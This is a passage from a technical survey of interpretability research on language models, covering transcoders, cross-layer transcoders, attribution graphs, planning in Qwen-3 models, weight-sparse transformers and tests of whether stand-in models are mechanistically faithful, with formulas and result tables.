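| Pythia 160M | 32 | 70.2% / 78.7% / 80.9% | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 67.2% / 77.5% / 81.1% | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 72.7% / – / 83.8% | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% / – / 79.4% | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% / – / 79.6% | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

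Skip transcoders did best on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders had clearer features than autoencoders but raised the loss more, which doesn't match the earlier finding of Dunefsky and colleagues. Doubling the number of active features also made the plain transcoder's loss worse, even though it should make reconstruction easier. That transcoder's training may have gone badly.

Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs and use skip transcoders instead, but their interpretability scores cover only the features. For Pythia 160M, $W_{\text{skip}}$ contains 768 × 768, or about 590,000, weights that nobody has described, and they left its analysis to later work. A linear map is easier to handle than a layer of neurons because its effect never depends on what else is in the input. However, some of the improvement in loss comes from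 moving part of the layer's computation into this map, which the interpretability score doesn't cover.

Skip transcoders also share a fault with autoencoders, called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead. A description of the general feature is then wrong in cases that a reader is unlikely to check.

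### Replacing the encoder with descriptions

A transcoder's encoder uses its weights to compute feature activations. If the features' descriptions are good enough, a language model should be able to predict those activations from the descriptions, making the encoder's weights unnecessary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, in effect applying OpenAI's swap-in test for neuron descriptions to a whole layer.

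1. Train a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token, and have a language model describe each feature in a sentence.
2. For each feature, show Llama 3 8B the description and a text, and ask how strongly the last token fits, from 0 to 9. Average the ten answers according to the probabilities that Llama gives them.
3. Rescale the predictions for each feature so that they have the same distribution as its true activations, and keep the 32 largest.
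4. Pass these through the transcoder's decoder, put the result into Pythia in place of the layer's output, and measure the loss on the next token.

This took about 327 million predictions across 10,000 texts. Pythia's own loss on these texts was 3.19 nats per token (nats are the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms). Paulo and Belrose express the damage by finding the earlier point in Pythia's training when its loss was as high as the damaged model's.

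| What takes the layer's place | Loss matches Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | about 25% of training |
| All activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of training |
| Zero | about the same as with descriptions |

Using the descriptions therefore worked hardly better than deleting the layer's output, despite all the computation they required. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only a random part of the features, the model did worse than when they set that part to zero. Without the rescaling in step 3, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. They beat the zero baseline when they rescaled to the true activations on the test texts, but a real replacement would not have access to those activations.

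The main cause is false activations. Even if the predictions were correct on 99% of the tokens where a feature is inactive, 32,768 features would produce more than 300 false activations per token, ten times the number of true ones. The actual figure was about 80%, which gives more than 6,000. Rescaling suppresses most of these, but also many correct predictions. A description that looks excellent in a test on 50 matching and 50 non-matching texts can therefore be useless in a running model, where almost every feature is inactive on any given token.

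In a companion experiment on Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI used a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 50 of which are active on each token. Using descriptions of the features, Llama 8B identified 42% of the active ones and ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones, leaving about 13,000 false alarms per token. EleutherAI estimates that at least 99.9% of the inactive features must be ruled out. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B raised the share of active features identified only to 44%. The share rose to 58% when EleutherAI also gave the reader model each description's score from earlier tests. The descriptions therefore seem to be a bigger weakness than the model reading them, although neither Llama model is close to the strongest models of 2026.

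Anthropic has since trained a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model turns a whole activation vector into text and another reconstructs the vector from that text alone. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to carry the information that was missing in step 2 above. But like a sparse autoencoder, this method describes a state of the network and doesn't imitate the computation that produced it.

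### Modelling only what fine-tuning changed

The errors of a transcoder matter less if it has less to explain. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared models before and after fine-tuning that teaches them to reason at length before answering. They left the base model's MLP layers in place and trained a transcoder $T$ beside each one to supply the difference:

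$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

Attention and everything else come from the fine-tuned model. The adapters are trained to match the fine-tuned model's final output and intermediate states. Training also feeds the output of one model's first layers into the other's last layers and penalises any change in the final output. This discourages the adapters from cancelling one another's errors, as jointly trained transcoders can.

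The difference was much simpler than the layers themselves, since the adapters needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the base and fine-tuned versions disagreed about the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Giving the base model the fine-tuned attention reduced this to 28.5%. Adding the sparsest adapters reduced it to 13.6%, and adding the densest reduced it to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% that Hu and colleagues reached by retraining the MLP layers without sparsity.

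Reasoning models often write "Wait" and start to check their work, which makes their answers long. Hu and colleagues traced one case in which the model wrote "Wait" after correctly finding that the answer was 70. The strongest contributions came from adapter features that promote words like "Wait". These features depended on others that respond to the prompt's formatting, and on the base model's own representations. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature seemed to check the result or represent doubt. Fine-tuning may therefore have trained the model to write "Wait" automatically, although the unexplained base layers could do some checking.

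Across the whole model, they found 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and 811 that respond to formatting, together about 2.5% of all adapter features. Removing them cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, as expected given how they chose the features. More informatively, responses became less than half as long (from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on one set of competition problems), while accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Altering 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on length.

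In the opposite experiment, they added only these features to the model without adapters. Its responses contained "wait" as often as before and were about three quarters as long as with the full adapters. Either group of features alone had little effect.

To test whether these results were specific to the adapters, Hu and colleagues also intervened in the fine-tuned model itself, subtracting the selected features' outputs at half strength. Its responses also became shorter, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Subtracting the outputs at full strength made the model incoherent.

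## 2025 and 2026: replacing every layer and tracing the result

A transcoder explains one MLP layer in terms of that layer's input, which earlier layers produce. Tracing an output back to the prompt therefore requires a stand-in for every MLP layer and a way to follow influence from one stand-in to the next. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, provides both. They developed it on a research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

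### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in an ordinary transcoder adds to the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the output of that MLP layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

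Training fits all layers together by minimising

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert w_i^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output and $w_i^\ell$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however active it is, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Including the length of the decoder vectors prevents the rescaling trick described in the previous section.

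This design suits models that repeat work across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information has to be amplified repeatedly or later additions will outweigh it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. It also shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, although the original model may go through some of the steps it removed.

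The extra decoder vectors make training require more computation. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a cross-layer transcoder needs decoder weights for 153 pairs of layers instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one on an H100, a graphics chip for data centres, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, has since made such training easier for other groups. Its developers trained 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

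Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. About 88 of them were active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### How often the replacement model agrees

Replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction, while attention runs as usual, gives a replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial continuations by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features did worse, as did the model's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero.

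*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B on prompts from its own experiments. The two figures don't show which stand-ins are better, because the models and prompts differ. Matching the top token is also a lenient test, since a replacement model passes even if it gives that token a probability of 51% where the original gave it 95%.

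### How errors build up

In a replacement model, each stand-in receives a residual stream that earlier stand-ins have already altered. To see what this can do, let $F_i$ be layer $i$ of the original model, including attention and the residual connection, and let $G_i$ be the same layer with a stand-in for its MLP. Both models start from the same input, and $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ are their states after layer $i$. The distance between those states is $d_i = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i \rVert$. Adding and subtracting $F_i(\tilde{x}_{i-1})$ gives

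$$d_i \le \lVert G_i(\tilde{x}_{i-1}) - F_i(\tilde{x}_{i-1}) \rVert + \lVert F_i(\tilde{x}_{i-1}) - F_i(x_{i-1}) \rVert \le e + K d_{i-1}.$$

Here $e$ limits the new error that a stand-in makes, and $K$ limits how much an original layer stretches an existing difference. Since $d_0$ is zero, $d_1$ is at most $e$, $d_2$ is at most $e + Ke$, and after $n$ layers

$$d_n \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} e\,K^{\,n-i} = e\,\frac{K^n - 1}{K - 1} \qquad (K \ne 1).$$

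Each layer's error can grow by a factor of $K$ for every layer that remains. With ten layers, $e = 0.01$ and $K = 1.2$, the bound is about 0.26, or 26 times the error of one layer. The first layer can account for 0.05 of this. With 18 layers, the bound rises to 1.28. If the layers don't stretch differences ($K = 1$), the bound for ten layers is 0.10.

This is a worst case, and real errors can partly cancel. However, the derivation also needs $e$ to hold at the altered activations $\tilde{x}_{i-1}$, but the stand-ins were trained on the original ones. A stand-in can be nearly perfect on every recorded activation and still be far off on the activations it receives from other stand-ins, so the reported reconstruction errors can't simply replace $e$.

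If we added and subtracted $G_i(x_{i-1})$ instead, $e$ could be the error on the original activations, but $K$ would then have to limit how much the stand-in can amplify differences between its inputs. A stand-in with JumpReLU generally has no such limit, because a feature jumps from zero to its threshold value when its input crosses the threshold.

(In a cross-layer transcoder, each reconstruction also depends on the altered streams at all earlier layers. The same bound holds if $e$ covers those inputs too, which is a stricter requirement.)

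Errors also accumulate in experiments with image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only its late MLP layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed about equally well in this test.

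### Correcting the errors on one prompt

Because half of the replacement model's predictions were wrong, Ameisen and colleagues trace a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model once on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and the gap between each MLP output and its reconstruction. They then hold the patterns and factors fixed and add each gap back as a constant, called the error term.

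With the error terms, every stand-in receives the original activations, so errors don't build up and the output on that prompt is identical to the original model's. This match isn't evidence that the stand-ins are good, because stand-ins that always output zero would also match, with the error terms supplying every MLP output.

The correction leaves part of the unit $h$ from the first section unexplained. On the input (0, 1), $h$ is 3 and the stand-in $8x_1 + 2x_2$ gives 2, so the error term is 1. If $x_2$ then falls to 0.5, $h$ falls to 1.5, but the corrected stand-in gives 1 + 1 = 2. The error term is fixed at its value on the original prompt, so it doesn't show how the missing part of $h$ depends on the inputs.

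### One prompt from input to output

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model produces an output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on each token, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. For per-layer transcoders on a single token, $w_{s \to t}$ is the product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector, as in the tracing method of Dunefsky and colleagues. Here it also includes routes through the attention heads and adds up the effects of all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$. With attention and rescaling fixed, all these routes are linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

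Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

1. On the word "Digital", three features are active that respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations. They all drive the same later features, so the researchers merge them by hand into one group, a supernode. "Analytics" and "Group" have their own supernodes.
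2. Attention heads carry this information to the last token. There it activates features that promote outputs with a D, an A or a G in the right place.
3. The features for D and A contribute to features that promote outputs starting with "DA", and these contribute to features for "DAG".
4. The "DAG" features raise the probability of the output. So do features that respond to being inside an acronym, and some information from the three words that reaches the output through attention heads alone.

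"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Pruning and scoring the graph

Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled edges along it. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

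$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different node thresholds for another invented acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
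|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score and the replacement score both measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes all the way back to the tokens, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Completeness averages each node's share of input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

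$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78.$$

The replacement score falls as paths get longer. In a chain of ten steps with 5% error at each, completeness is 0.95 but the replacement score is only 0.60. This probably explains why Ameisen and colleagues found similar completeness but different replacement scores for two graphs of the same prompt, both pruned with the default settings. Completeness was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. For smaller models, *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95.

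A high replacement score doesn't mean that the uncorrected replacement model behaves like the original. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind tested this in a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. They fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 with all of them in place at once, so that each was trained to work despite the others' errors. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

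They also found that skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's layers better than plain transcoders, but did not generally improve the replacement score. They suspect that the linear path passes earlier errors on to later layers. This weakens Paulo and colleagues' case for skip transcoders, at least for tracing circuits.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Since a graph describes the local replacement model, its paths are only hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses by changing features in the original model, usually setting every feature in a supernode to the negative of its value. Suppressing "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" weakened the features for the corresponding letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA". Suppressing the single feature for A in second place barely affected the output until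 they suppressed it five times as strongly.

Some of this agreement is automatic. The intervention changes the MLP outputs along the same decoder vectors the researchers used to calculate the edges, and it keeps attention fixed, so a direct effect on the next feature is almost certain. The more informative test is whether that feature then affects others as the graph predicts.

As a broader check, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but less reliable for the size of an effect. The discrepancies that compounded over later layers, mentioned in the first section, also affected the size of the effects much more than their direction. The researchers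 suspect this is because they held the rescaling factors fixed.

For the problem "36+59", Haiku's graph has one path that computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the graph if the model then added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

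Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to more complex behaviour in Haiku. In the best-known example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which the model uses alongside the two-step route.

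Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, reproduced this on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and that of "Sacramento" rose to 0.30. These features can therefore control the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such large changes may be necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

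Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so published examples make the method look more successful than it usually is.

### Where the graphs fail

Sometimes the important step is in the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to tokens after "(b)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which it does by attending to that option.

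The research group OpenMOSS has started to fill this gap by adding sparse replacements for the attention layers. Neuronpedia now generates the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

In other cases the error terms hide the explanation. Haiku refused a request for malware when the letters of the request were scrambled, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them. The transcoder's training data probably contained little scrambled text.

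Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the features for declining are off. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

A single graph also describes only one prompt. The weights between features are the same for every prompt and could in principle describe the model in general, but in the 18-layer model many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active makes the list of top connections easier to interpret, but misses cases where one feature keeps another inactive. The joint review on Neuronpedia adds that transcoders can break up geometric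 structure. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas the graphs show separate features for different combinations of inputs.

### Planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used circuit tracing with per-layer transcoders to study whether five Qwen-3 language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan words in advance. They define planning as having an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough to meet this definition. For example, one could predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan.

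The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In its graph, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article, and they drive features that promote "an".

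The researchers then set these planning features to zero where a model had correctly chosen "an", which lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying the features by five where a model had failed to choose "an" raised that probability sharply. This also worked for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default. Multiplying random features did not help.

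Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features directly promote "an", by repeating the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The influence therefore passes largely through other features, as the graph indicates. This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

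To study longer plans, the researchers had the models complete rhyming couplets. The graphs for the larger models show features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to these features and picks a word that rhymes. When the researchers suppressed them and inserted features for a different rhyme, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%, so the features control the later word.

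To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and had the model complete them again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from these lines than from the original ones, so the model had apparently not chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found stronger evidence of backward planning in Haiku, where features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began and influenced how the model wrote it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

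### Training a sparse model alongside a dense one

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the model is less likely to spread a concept across many channels.

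To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and channels) that could still perform it with every other node fixed at its average value. Over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

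Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full, unpruned model would fail to close nested lists correctly if they were long enough, and it did. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the failure was otherwise unexpected. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

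Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they can't replace the models people use. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried training a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one. They connected the two before every attention and MLP layer with a "bridge", which consists of an encoder that converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training has three aims:

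- the encoder and decoder should predict each model's activations from the other's;
- if the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes, the output should match the dense model's;
- if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, the output should match too.

The error bound requires training the sparse layers on activations from other sparse layers. The mixed runs do this and ordinary transcoder training does not, but each mixed run switches between the models only once. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 256 possible mixtures, most of which switch more than once.

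In a preliminary test, the researchers changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A similar change on another task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge can find a useful direction in the dense model, but they don't establish that the dense model computes the type of mark through the same connections as the sparse one.

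### Readable circuits that the model does not use

The search for small circuits can select any set of nodes that performs the task, even if those nodes work differently in the full model. Later experiments with weight-sparse models on short English sentences show several ways this can go wrong.

In one task, the model has to follow a name with "he" or "she". An attention head in the full model attends to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, but the circuit still gives the right answer because the remaining nodes are nearly inactive except on names. The circuit is easy to read, but it lacks the step by which the full model finds the name. Pruning can also change what a node responds to, as with one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the pruned circuit.

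The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. A small circuit with high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the full model contains the circuit's mechanism.

Such a circuit can also behave differently on new inputs. In another task, each sentence contained two names, and the pronoun at the end had to match the first. All the sentences used for pruning paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target accuracy, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when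 both names had the same gender.

These experiments are evidence against the pruning method, not against weight-sparse training itself. They also set the removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than fixing the nodes at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely impairs its performance on the task, and acknowledge that full confidence would require a stricter test. Attribution graphs are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because their pruning ranks nodes by calculated influence rather than searching for a combination that gives the right answer.

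*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for whole tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This supports weight-sparse training, but a circuit can be wrong even if each of its weights is interpretable.

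## 2025 and 2026: tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows exactly how a trained language model computes its answers, so researchers cannot check a transcoder's explanation against the true mechanism. In 2025 and 2026, several groups therefore fitted stand-ins to small networks that they already understood, because they had either set the weights by hand or designed the units to be readable. They wanted to measure mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a stand-in reaches its output by the same steps as the original network.

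Olah thinks researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. If its features are clear and add up to the right activations, the description may be awkward to use, but it isn't misleading. A transcoder describes how the layer computes its output. It can have clear features and a low error on the recorded data but compute the output differently from the layer, so the two may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

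### Many mechanisms for one output

Olah compares the problem to sorting. To sort the list 3, 2, 1, one program swaps neighbours in the wrong order, and passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before it reaches 1, 2, 3. Another program swaps the smallest number with the first one and finishes after one swap. Both always return a sorted list, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that neural networks leave at least as much room for alternative explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two inputs, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

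They then tried to interpret each unit in these subnetworks as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into "off" and "on". A unit often allows several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are. The unit computes "or" if the dividing line is at 0.25, and "and" if it is at 0.75. Méloux and colleagues counted only interpretations in which every gate follows consistently from the gates below it, and still found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in total.

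Intervening on the units also failed to identify a single algorithm. The researchers wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 successful matches.

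The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. With two units per hidden layer, the median network had 38 combinations of subnetwork and interpretation, and with five it had 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest subnetwork didn't single out one explanation.

XOR has only four input combinations, so these tests constrain the explanation much less than a large body of text would. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 adequate subnetworks. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do both.

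Matching every intermediate layer rules out many alternatives. The two sorting programs differ after their first swap, and Olah suggests that two programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. Matching a single layer's output still doesn't fully determine the transcoder, because many sets of features can add up to the same output and the transcoder only needs to match the layer on the training data.

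### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example, from August 2025, is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU units per input do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For $x_i = -0.4$, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns these two units for each input without special help.

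Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. Each of them was the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

With the round numbers $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. This is 1 on $p$, so the feature correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. On other examples the feature is almost always inactive, because the sum can't exceed 2 if any of the three inputs is zero.

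The features for positive $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ were still there, but their encoder vectors had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$ is 1 when only $x_1$ is on, and 0 on $p$. (These weights are an illustration, not the ones the transcoder learned.)

A stand-in with these weights reproduces the output on $p$ exactly, using one active feature where the original layer has three active units. But if the first three inputs are 0.5 instead of 1, the layer outputs three values of 0.5 and the stand-in outputs only zeros. The memorising feature receives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and each rotated feature receives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and ReLU turns these negative values into zero.

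Language models memorise some of their training data, and a feature for a text they have memorised would be faithful. Here the feature for $p$ is unfaithful because the transcoder has memorised $p$, while the absolute-value layer treats it like any other input.

Olah gives two necessary conditions for this. The transcoder's training data must contain a repeated example, and training must reward sparsity. When he varied both, the amount of memorising depended on their product. (He scored a feature by how much more it contributes in the direction of $p$ than to any single output. A feature that writes 1 to all three outputs scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$, and one that writes to only one of them scores 0.)

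In the round-number example, the memorising feature reduces the number of active features by two whenever $p$ occurs, but the rotated features cause errors on other inputs. If only $x_2$ is non-zero, at −0.4, the feature for $x_1$ wrongly activates at 0.24. Memorising $p$ therefore seems worthwhile only if $p$ is common and active features are heavily penalised.

### Comparing Jacobians

The true layer and the memorising transcoder agree on $p$ but respond differently to small changes in it. The Jacobian is the table of these responses at one point. Its entry $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at $p$ are

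$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ falls by 0.1, the layer lowers only its first output, but the transcoder lowers all three.

Comparing the weights directly would be less useful, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Reordering a layer's units, or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, changes neither the output nor the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of one matrix for each active unit, the outer product of that unit's outgoing and incoming weights. Jacobians at many different inputs therefore also reflect which units are active together.

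Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2,$$

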